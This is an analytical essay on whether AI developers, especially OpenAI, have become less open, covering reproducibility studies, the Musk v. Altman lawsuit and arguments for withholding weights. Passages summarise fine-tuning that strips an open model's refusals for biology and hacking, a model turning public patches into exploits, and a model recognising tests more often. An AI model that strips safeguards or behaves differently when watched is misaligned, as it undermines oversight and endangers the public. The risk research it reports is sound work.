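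Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, wasn't surprised by the findings. A drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, but an AI company usually gains little by revealing a technical advance. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, cited Google's 2017 transformer paper as a warning to companies. Google patented parts of the technology, but Abdalla said nobody pays Google for it.

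The preprint is better evidence that most AI start-ups contribute little to the scientific literature than that frontier developers have become more closed. Many unicorns sell products built on other companies' models and may never have had much research to publish. The definition of a unicorn also excludes Google, Meta, Microsoft and other publicly traded companies. OpenAI's large share of the citations doesn't mean that it publishes freely now, because its early papers have had years to collect them.

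### More openness at AI conferences

AI research papers have meanwhile become much better documented. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) analysed 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. They used a language model to check each paper for seven things that help others repeat an experiment: pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm), working code, public datasets, how the data was split for training and testing, hardware, software versions and experimental settings. They tested the method against 400 papers that people had already labelled.

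About 92% of the papers reported experiments. Among these, the share that offered code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share that used public datasets rose from 68% to 91%. The share that did both rose from 11% to 64%. The share of papers that covered at least five of the seven items rose from 8% in 2014 to 43% in 2024.

Coakley and colleagues also estimated how many of the papers other researchers could successfully reproduce. They didn't rerun any experiments. Instead they borrowed success rates from an earlier study, in which researchers had reproduced 86% of papers with both code and data but only 33% of papers with data alone. In 2024, 64% of papers had both and another 27% had only data, and in 2014 the figures were 11% and 57%:

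2014: 0.11 × 86% + 0.57 × 33% ≈ 28%

2024: 0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

The direction of the change is believable, but the estimate is fragile. The earlier study's rates came from 22 papers, with six successes among the seven that had code and data and five among the 15 that had only data. If one more of those seven papers had failed, the estimate for 2024 would drop from 64% to about 55%. The language model also checked only whether a paper mentioned a link to code, so a paper with a broken link or incomplete code counted the same as one with complete code.

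Most of the improvement seems to have come from researchers' own habits rather than conference rules. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and other conferences followed. Coakley and colleagues compared the trends for the seven items at each conference before and after the checklists, and found faster improvement afterwards in only 15 of 35 cases, which is what one might expect from chance. The exception was hardware, which authors described more often at every conference, especially NeurIPS.

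### How both trends can be true

The conference study measures how well researchers document the work they publish, so it excludes work that companies decide not to publish. Suppose a laboratory finishes ten projects a year. At first it publishes all ten and shares the code for three, so 30% of its papers have code. Later it keeps its six most valuable projects secret and publishes the other four, three of them with code. The share with code rises to 75%, although outsiders learn about far fewer of the laboratory's methods.

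Something like this may have happened in industry. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that companies accounted for about 10% of participation in AI papers on the preprint site arXiv, ten times their share in other fields there, and that this share had almost doubled in a decade. At the five conferences, the share of papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since declined. Since 2018, papers with industry authors were documented at least as thoroughly as purely academic ones, and usually more so.

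Coakley and colleagues suggest that the papers companies still publish may be essentially academic research. Companies might share code and data because it no longer gives them an advantage. This explanation fits what former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times about papers the company was reluctant to publish, but the conference data can't confirm it, because the data would look the same if companies had simply improved their sharing habits.

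Coakley and colleagues sometimes describe the decline in industry's share as a fall in the number of industry papers, but their graph shows percentages. The conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so industry could have published more papers even as its share fell. The decline also seems to have begun before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it is hard to attribute entirely to the commercial race that followed.

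That growth is another reason the two trends can coexist. If a frontier developer that would have sent 50 papers to these conferences in 2024 had sent none, the total would have fallen by about 0.4%. The figures for AI research as a whole mostly reflect work by universities and smaller projects, so they would barely change if every frontier developer stopped publishing its most important methods.

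### What nobody has measured

None of these studies measures the share of important methods that companies never publish. Calculating it would require a list of everything the companies had discovered, which they keep secret. Outsiders learn of some unpublished methods later, when another laboratory publishes something similar or an employee talks, but they can't tell how many remain secret.

Deciding which methods are important is also hard. Counting papers gives a minor improvement to a benchmark the same weight as the transformer. Citations are a better guide to the importance of published work, but unpublished methods have no citations to count.

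All of these studies also count a paper published two years late the same as a prompt one, even though a competitor would value the early version much more. For methods that companies eventually publish, researchers could measure the delay by comparing the paper's date with the date the company first used the method, if the company disclosed that date.

Frontier developers could publish some of the missing figures without revealing any methods. Google DeepMind, for example, could report how many papers its staff submitted for internal approval each year, how many it delayed or rejected, and how long the delays lasted.

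## Did OpenAI break a promise to be open?

OpenAI has become less open about how it builds its strongest models. Whether it broke its word depends on what it had promised. The founders described their plans for sharing in a public announcement, legal filings and emails to each other, and they were more cautious in the emails.

### What the founders wrote between 2015 and 2017

In June 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman sent Musk a plan for an AI laboratory and suggested "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk replied, "Agree on all". Their exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In a November email that OpenAI (2024) later published, Altman proposed that the board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

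OpenAI became a Delaware non-profit on 8 December 2015. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes its certificate of incorporation. In the certificate, OpenAI committed to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". This committed OpenAI only to trying, and the certificate doesn't define when open-sourcing is "applicable". The certificate also dedicated OpenAI's property irrevocably to its stated purposes. But under the bylaws, the directors voted on changes to the certificate, so outsiders had little protection if the board changed its mind.

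Three days later, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself to the public. It wrote that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as "papers, blog posts, or code", and that it would share any patents "with the world". It didn't mention any reason it might hold work back. The Next Web's *OpenAI is a $1 billion nonprofit dedicated to artificial intelligence research* repeated both pledges the same day.

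The founders wrote the announcement largely to attract staff. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, wanted it to appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". OpenAI couldn't match its rivals' pay. In early 2016 it offered new researchers a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of about $125,000, while one scientist it wanted to hire earned $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year at Google. Freedom to publish was one thing it could offer instead, though the emails don't show how many people joined for that reason.

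On 2 January 2016, an acquaintance warned Musk that open-sourcing AI could be dangerous and sent him a blog post about it. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever summarised the post as arguing that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe system. He concluded that "it will make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He took the "open" in the name to mean that "everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI", but thought it was "totally OK to not share the science".

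Sutskever added in parentheses at the end of that sentence that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

The remark in brackets shows that Sutskever saw full sharing as temporary and partly as a way to hire people. He may still have been sincere about sharing in 2016, since someone can believe in publishing research and also notice that it attracts good colleagues. But three weeks after inviting researchers to join a laboratory that would encourage them to publish, he and Musk already expected it to become more secretive.

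Brockman was prepared to tell journalists some of this. In March 2016, a fact-checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted a reply saying that doing so was the best approach for now, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". The draft added that OpenAI would still be "giving away all the benefits of all of our research". Musk approved the wording.

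OpenAI made its firmest statement about sharing that September, when it applied to the US tax authority for charitable status. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI called regularly sharing its research with the public "central to the mission of OpenAI". It said it would "share software it has developed with the world under open source software licenses" and did not plan to help develop commercial products. In the passages ABC News quoted, OpenAI didn't mention that it might share less later. However, the application described plans, which charities are allowed to change. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises non-profits, said OpenAI would have to report such changes in its annual tax returns and had done so.

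### What could outsiders have known?

Sutskever's email was private until March 2024, when OpenAI (2024) published it in response to a lawsuit from Musk. OpenAI cited it as proof that "Elon understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. In the main text of the post, OpenAI ended its quotation from the email just before the bracketed remark about recruitment.

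OpenAI had given the public an earlier warning on a mission page from around 2017, where it wrote that in the long term it expected to set up formal processes for "keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". In the same sentence, it promised not to "keep information private for private benefit".

People who joined or funded OpenAI in December 2015 therefore had no public warning that it would become more secretive, apart from the vague phrase "when applicable" in the certificate. Those who joined in 2018 could have known. But anyone relying on the mission page would have expected OpenAI to become more secretive for safety reasons, because it had explicitly ruled out secrecy for private gain.

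### How the wording changed after 2018

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left the board. In it, OpenAI said that it published most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. OpenAI committed to using any influence it gained over AGI for everyone's benefit, and to avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power".

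By 2023, OpenAI was disclosing less about training and more about risks, as the Charter had forecast. But the Charter attributed the change to safety and security, while Sutskever mainly cited competition when he defended the secrecy around GPT-4. Readers of the Charter had no reason to expect OpenAI to withhold a model's size to stay ahead of Google.

OpenAI also amended its certificate of incorporation in April 2020, according to its own court motion (OpenAI, 2025). It replaced a commitment to "seek to open source technology" with one to "seek to distribute it for the public benefit when applicable". It also changed its stated purpose from funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Two months later, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, which fits the new wording much better than the old.

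The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, two months after Altman published *Our principles*. Altman doesn't mention the Charter in that post, so readers can't tell whether his five principles replace it, add to it or restate parts of it. Both texts say that AI should benefit everyone and that power should not end up with a few people. But Altman emphasizes access much more, and wants to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". He also wants democratic processes to settle important questions about AI, so that AI companies don't make all the decisions.

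Altman does not commit to publishing research, even on safety. He writes that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny", but that scrutiny depends on what OpenAI discloses, and under these principles OpenAI alone still decides what to disclose.

Altman also promises to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". His post doesn't meet that standard very well. It explains how OpenAI's worries about GPT-2 led to gradual deployment, but not why the new principles omit the Charter's passage on publishing. OpenAI could easily have explained the omission, because it had already defended its secrecy elsewhere.

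### The lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI

Musk first sued OpenAI in a state court in February 2024. He dropped that case in June and brought a federal one, *Musk v. Altman*, in August. He had founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He and xAI eventually made 26 claims against OpenAI, including that it had breached a founding agreement. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed half of them early on, and in October 2025 Musk gave up his remaining contract claim, according to OpenAI's motion.

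Musk's main surviving claim was that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Such a trust can arise when someone gives money for a specific charitable purpose, and the recipient must then respect that purpose. Musk had contributed about $38 million. In a ruling described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), the judge summarised his claim that he had given the money on two basic conditions, "that OpenAI be open source" and that it stay a non-profit.

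OpenAI replied that the donations were for general purposes and came with no such terms. It also argued that Musk couldn't sue because he had given the money through intermediaries, and that he had waited too long. The judge rejected the argument about intermediaries and sent the case to trial, though she found the evidence about Musk's terms unclear. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that in 2025 she had refused to block the conversion because the existence of a trust "remains a toss-up".

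Musk's "Yup" weakens his claim about open source. According to its California registration, OpenAI received its first assets on 7 January 2016, five days after he agreed that it could later stop sharing its science. If open-sourcing was a fundamental condition of his support, he should have objected then. But Sutskever was writing about the period just before someone builds very powerful AI. Musk could have accepted secrecy at that stage and still expected OpenAI to release something like GPT-3, which was far less powerful.

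The trial began in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding that day and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. The court therefore didn't decide whether Musk's money came with an open-source condition, or whether OpenAI had broken one.

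The time limit was three years, so the verdict implies that Musk had grounds to sue before about August 2021 and knew, or should have known, it. By then OpenAI had set up its for-profit arm, removed "open source" from its certificate and licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft. A defendant can argue both that it did nothing wrong and that, if it did, the other side should have complained sooner, so the verdict doesn't mean that OpenAI admitted to a change of purpose.

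Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). There seems to have been no appeal ruling by early December 2026. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and plenty of evidence supported the jury's answer. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (University of Western Australia) predicts that an appeal would depend on a narrow legal question, such as when a reasonable person should have noticed that OpenAI had changed. Even if Musk won the appeal, he would not necessarily get a ruling on what OpenAI had promised.

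### Four meanings of "open"

People who disagree about OpenAI's record often have different meanings of "open" in mind. OpenAI's own documents support at least four.

| Meaning | Documents that support it | Conduct that fits | Conduct that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source: others can run and modify the technology | 2015 certificate; 2016 tax application | Gym, Baselines, GPT-2, Whisper, gpt-oss | Keeping the weights of GPT-3 and every later flagship private |
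| Open publication: others can read how the technology works | 2015 announcement; 2016 tax application; the Charter's description of 2018 practice | Detailed papers on GPT-3 and InstructGPT | The GPT-4 report and the GPT-6 system cards, on training |
| Broad access: many people can use the technology | 2015 announcement; 2020 certificate; *Our principles* | Free use of ChatGPT; the API | Limited access to GPT-3 at first; the unreleased mathematics model |
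| Broad benefit: everyone gains from the technology | Sutskever's email; the Charter; 2020 certificate | Free products; the non-profit's stake in the company | Any gains that go mainly to investors and staff |

The promise to open-source technology has the clearest legal text behind it, but the words "when applicable" weaken that text considerably. Nobody could have used it to demand the weights of a particular model. It still expressed a preference for open source, and from 2020 OpenAI usually did not open-source its strongest models.

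Most researchers in 2015 probably took "open" to mean open publication, because the announcement specifically mentioned papers, blog posts and code. OpenAI's behaviour has also changed most in publication. The GPT-3 paper would have satisfied many of those researchers even without the weights, but the GPT-4 report would not have.

OpenAI's conduct since 2020 best fits a reading of "open" as broad access. In March 2024, OpenAI wrote that hundreds of millions of people used the free version of its AI every day, far more than could have run a large model's weights themselves. This reading has some support in the 2015 announcement, where OpenAI called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". But the founders' drafts suggest that they also wanted to distribute power, which people don't gain by using ChatGPT. Musk wanted to spread the technology so that its power was "not overly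 concentrated", and Altman warned in his version against leaving AI "in the hands of the few".

Sutskever defined "open" as broad benefit, a standard that almost no decision about publishing could violate. OpenAI could withhold all its papers and model weights and still argue that the secrecy served humanity. One can at least look at who has gained so far. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) valued the non-profit's stake in the business at about $130 billion, roughly a quarter of the $500 billion at which investors had recently valued the company. Microsoft held 27%. During the trial, Brockman put the value of his own stake at about $30 billion. The non-profit's share could do a great deal of good, but the public benefits from it only when the non-profit spends the money well, whereas free products already benefit people.

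### Did OpenAI change its aim?

The argument that OpenAI broke a promise starts with its application for tax exemption, a valuable public privilege, in which it told the authorities that sharing research was central to its mission. In 2020 it removed the words "open source" from its certificate of incorporation, which it had little reason to do if it thought they already allowed it to keep its best models private. When it withheld GPT-4's details three years later, Sutskever called its earlier openness "wrong", which suggests that OpenAI had changed its plan.

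OpenAI's defence is that sharing was always a means to its aim of benefiting humanity. A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Associated Press in 2024 that its missions and goals had remained constant while its way of pursuing them had evolved. The private emails are good evidence for this defence because the founders wrote them years before OpenAI had a product to protect. In June 2015 Altman expected to keep some work private, as did Sutskever in January 2016 and Brockman that March. OpenAI told the public much the same in 2017 and 2018. It also found that its research would cost billions of dollars, far more than the roughly $133 million in donations it received between 2016 and 2020. It might never have built the models that people now want it to share if it had insisted on giving everything away.

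The defence is convincing about OpenAI's aim, at least as Sutskever and the Charter described it, but less so about its promise. OpenAI never promised unconditionally to release its strongest models, so selling access to GPT-3 didn't by itself break its word. But it did write that it would not keep information private for private benefit, and its secrecy about GPT-4 is hard to reconcile with that.

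OpenAI could argue that protecting its lead serves the public because its revenue pays for its mission. That is partly true, but its investors and employees have also gained from that lead since the company set up its for-profit arm in 2019. The promise on the mission page had no exception for secrets that benefit both them and the public. The researchers who joined early for less money because they expected to publish therefore have the strongest complaint. Musk's is weaker, because he knew within weeks of OpenAI's founding that the sharing might not last.

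## Are there good reasons to withhold models and methods?

OpenAI could have had good reasons to become more secretive even if it had promised not to. Developers who withhold models and methods mainly argue that openness would help criminals, speed up a dangerous race or give away work they paid for. These arguments are much stronger for withholding some things than for withholding others.

### Weights that nobody can recall

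In July 2025, Altman postponed the release of gpt-oss to run more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, in a post that *OpenAI CEO* (2025) reproduces.

A company that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the monitoring, customer bans and filter updates it can use on its own servers. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made this point in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Refusals also offer little protection, because people with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. When AISI gave hacking tasks to DeepSeek V4-Pro and to GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the models' safeguards barely interfered.

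The best reply is that closed models aren't safe either. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) warns that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on closed models, and Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

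That shows secrecy isn't enough to prevent harm, but the two kinds of release still differ. OpenAI could restrict its models after the break-in, but Z.ai can't restrict copies of GLM-5.2. Several of the letter's signers also sell computing power, which customers need to run open models. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has taken over this debate.

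### What a release adds to what people already have

If people can already do something harmful with a search engine or an older model, a new release may not make the world much more dangerous. The extra harm that a release makes possible is its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess it, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out in six steps:

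1. Specify the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Consider the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of how much the release would add.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Criminals wrote fraudulent emails long before language models existed, and email filters catch many of them whether a person or a model wrote them. An open model might make these emails cheaper to write, so an assessor would need to know how much the cost of writing limits fraud today. The existing risk and defences are completely different for biological weapons, so they need a separate assessment. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the research in 2024 and found too little evidence to judge the marginal risk of open models properly for threats such as cyberattacks and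 bioweapons.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI investigated whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach the High level of its Preparedness Framework in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI also checked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

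*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's staff tested an open-weight model by acting as attackers. They assumed the attackers were a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained versions of it further on biology or on hacking exercises.

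The refusals almost disappeared, and gpt-oss kept its general abilities. The extra training improved its biology scores, but it still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. The two did about equally well on a set of outside biology tests. The extra training on hacking hardly helped, and neither model could complete the simulated attacks on whole networks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area.

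On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as the released version of gpt-oss. The version that Wallace and colleagues trained for harm was generally the strongest open model. But they didn't give the competing models the same training, so this comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added. They concluded that the release might slightly increase what people could do with open models in biology.

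These tests are much more useful than checking whether a model refuses harmful requests, since an attacker would remove the refusals. But they have limits. OpenAI judged the safety of a model it wanted to release, although METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the biosecurity group SecureBio gave feedback. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get further. The result also applies only to gpt-oss. Thirteen months later, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, two levels above its rating for gpt-oss, so the 2025 tests don't support releasing a current flagship.

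Judging each release by its marginal risk can also miss risk that builds up over many releases. Suppose ten developers in turn release open models, each scoring two points higher than the last on a test of dangerous abilities. Each developer can truthfully say that it added very little, but together they have raised the highest score among open models by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering the total risk as well.

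In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) urged researchers to disregard the arguments that someone else will soon publish the same thing or that earlier work already contains most of it, and to choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow. The right approach depends on who is deciding. A company acting alone can't undo other companies' releases, so the better guide for it is marginal risk, the risk that its own release would add. A government can set a rule for everyone, so it should pay more attention to where a series of releases would lead.

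### Does publishing help attackers or defenders more?

Shevlane and Dafoe considered the wider problem that the same paper can help one person cause harm and another prevent it. They called the difference between these effects the offence-defence balance of knowledge.

Attackers gain most from a publication if they are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. Defenders gain if they didn't already know about the danger and an effective defence exists that can spread easily.

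Software flaws usually pass this test. A programmer can often fix one within weeks, and users' computers install the fix automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings, and the only complete solution was to replace the system. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that both sides of the GPT-2 debate had borrowed too freely from software security. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped replicate the model, had compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so common for software flaws, but no patch can stop readers from believing fake articles.

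Even software has become a less favourable case. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A published fix shows where the flaw is, but exploiting it before users updated once took considerable skill. A cheap model that can do this therefore moves many more people into the Goldilocks zone.

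The risks may be worse in biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that a capable model might let attackers act quickly, while a defence against a new virus takes years. He therefore rejected the Microsoft letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more. But he wrote that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open-weight models. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good, and wanted mandatory tests of both open and closed models to determine which are dangerous.

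Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI before becoming OpenAI's head of strategic futures, expects the balance to change as models improve. Just after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Ball wrote in a post reproduced in Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* (2026) that open models of that ability probably add too little danger to notice, but that the danger from later ones would be noticeable. In a follow-up, Ball predicted that without a technical breakthrough, the national security risks of releasing the most capable models would become "simply too severe", but didn't think they had yet.

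This position is easier to defend than Sutskever's 2023 claim that open-sourcing powerful AI is simply a bad idea, because it depends on what a model can do, and people can collect evidence about that. Ball was writing in a personal capacity, and OpenAI signed the letter in favour of open weights.

### Racing and revenue

The classic analysis of how openness affects competition is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic implications of openness in AI development* (2017), which argues that publishing code and scientific methods could narrow the gap between competitors around the time when someone builds advanced AI. This would make it more likely that a developer could win only by skipping any safety measure that slowed it down.

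A company that is six months ahead of its rivals can spend three months on safety tests and still be first. If publishing its methods cuts that lead to one month, the same tests would put it in second place. Bostrom thought that openness about safety measures and a developer's goals looked beneficial, and that the short-term effects of openness were mostly good. He was concerned about the later effects of openness about code and science.

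This argument works only if the leader uses its lead to work on safety. If it uses the time to train its next model sooner, secrecy preserves the lead without making anyone safer. OpenAI spent several months testing GPT-4 before launching it, but outsiders can't tell how much of its lead it has used for safety since.

Openness can also slow competitors down. In an October 2022 email that came out in Musk's lawsuit, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Ball similarly calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because companies have less reason to build expensive data centres if free models take their customers. Mowshowitz agrees that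 open models reduce investment but thinks that releasing them also helps others catch up.

Releasing weights could speed up a race between AI developers or slow it down. Publishing a training method is more likely to speed it up, because the method helps competitors build stronger models without immediately giving customers a free alternative.

Ball also argued that if open models dominate, governments will end up paying for AI, a future the post described as "full AI communism". Interconnects' *Kimi K3* discusses this under the heading of open models as the "economic Achilles heel" of frontier laboratories. The argument is about who pays for AI, and a free model does not become more dangerous because it forces down a competitor's prices.

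The commercial argument for withholding doesn't depend on safety. A company that spends heavily on a discovery needs a way to earn that money back, and patents don't work well for AI. An inventor has to publish a method to patent it, but an AI company can't see which training methods a competitor uses in its own data centres, so it would struggle to enforce the patent. The standard example is Google's transformer patents, which Abdalla said nobody pays for.

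Even a short lead can be valuable. In June 2026, before the post on Kimi K3, Ball wrote that frontier developers make their money in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up and margins fall (quoted by Willison). Openness has commercial benefits too. According to a reader's notes on his paper, Bostrom observed that companies do open research partly to build the skills they need to use other people's discoveries. But a company can get this benefit by sharing some of its research while withholding its most valuable methods.

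Society accepts some secrecy to encourage investment, but it usually gets more in return than it does from secret training methods. Anyone can read a patent, and it expires after about 20 years, whereas a secret training method may never become public.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy prevents outsiders from repeating a developer's work, which is a particular problem for safety claims. Anyone with enough computing power can run a version of OpenAI's worst-case tests on gpt-oss, because its weights are public. GPT-6 Astra's weights are not, so the public has to rely on tests by OpenAI and the few groups it lets in.

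Some safety research also needs weights. AISI's team that studies models' internal workings depends on them for part of its work. Researchers can use smaller open models instead, but these may not behave like the strongest ones. For instance, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, and researchers would need access to that model to study what happens inside it when this occurs.

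The public also can't hold a company responsible for problems it never hears about. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Customers could not have discovered this through the API. When disclosure is voluntary, though, a company that reports its own failures may look worse than one that hides them.

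Concentration of power is the oldest objection to secrecy. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of letting a few people create very powerful AI and choose its values. Amodei's main fear is also about power, but he worries about authoritarian governments building stronger models than democracies do. Those governments would also get any weights and methods that developers publish. That is a good reason not to publish a model with military uses, but a poor answer to people who worry about the power of AI companies, because secrecy leaves that power in place.

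### How much time does secrecy buy?

If open models match closed ones a few months later, secrecy can delay the spread of an ability but not prevent it. Researchers usually measure this lag by comparing models of equal ability:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of the first closed model that scored at least as high

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used this method and found that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, which came out 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and Mozilla used METR's data on how long a task a model can complete. Their estimates and AISI's are fairly close:

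| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Mozilla's figure shows how a lag in time relates to a gap in ability. The length of task that closed models can complete half the time, measured by how long it would take a person, has been doubling every 5.5 months. If closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can, then:

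lag = 5.5 months × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours, so an open model released at the same time would manage about seven.

It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Mozilla found that open models' task lengths were doubling faster, every 3.9 months, and at those rates they would catch up in about 11 months. AISI also found a narrower gap than in 2025, when it measured 6 to 10 months. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap in general ability widened slightly.

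The lag between closed and open models is a reasonable estimate of the delay gained by keeping weights private. If a company published its strongest model's weights on launch day, people could use the model without safeguards that day. If it keeps them private, people have to wait about four to seven months for something similar. AISI describes this as preparation time for defenders with access to the closed model to find and fix flaws. The delay is useful only if they do so.

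The lag is a much worse guide to the value of keeping methods secret, because competitors are also short of computing power. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, is within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August. Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. GPT-5 took about 11 times as many, 6.6 × 10^25, though Epoch AI labels that figure speculative. Moonshot is so short of chips that it stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

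Even with OpenAI's complete recipe, a company in this position would need time to find chips and train a model. If that took three months and the total lag was four, secrecy would account for only one month of the lag.

Distillation, by contrast, may make the measured lag understate the value of secret methods, because it helps competitors catch up without knowing those methods. Amodei argues that it brings Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude explains part of Kimi K3's performance but nothing close to all of it, and quotes one guess that it accounts for 15% of the model's unusually large gains on benchmarks. But a developer that sells access loses some of the protection secrecy provides, because competitors can train on its model's answers.

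The estimates also measure the gap from a closed model's release. OpenAI had already had GPT-4 for seven months when it launched the model, so a developer's lead can be much longer than estimated. Open models may also do better on benchmarks than in practice. Mowshowitz put Kimi K3 four to six months behind the frontier overall, with its pretraining further behind.

Nobody can separate these effects well enough to say how many months of lead a developer gains by keeping its methods secret. Still, well-funded competitors have repeatedly matched closed models within a year, despite having fewer chips and no access to the methods. A lead of a few months can cover most of the period in which a model is profitable and give defenders time to fix software, but it is too short to prevent a dangerous ability from becoming available elsewhere.

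### Which secrets does the safety argument cover?

Developers often justify everything they withhold with a single sentence about competition and safety, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. But the reasons seem to differ considerably from item to item.

| Item | Safety reason to withhold it | Commercial reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the strongest models | Strong if tests find dangerous abilities that open models lack | Strong |
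| Training recipes | Moderate, mainly because of racing | Strong |
| Names of data sources | Weak | Strong, including the fear of lawsuits |
| Total training compute | Very weak | Moderate |
| Risk findings | Strong for instructions, weak for conclusions | Mainly reputation |

The case for withholding weights depends on the model. It is good for GPT-6 Astra because of its Critical rating, but it was weak for the smallest versions of GPT-3, which were about as large as a model OpenAI had already released.

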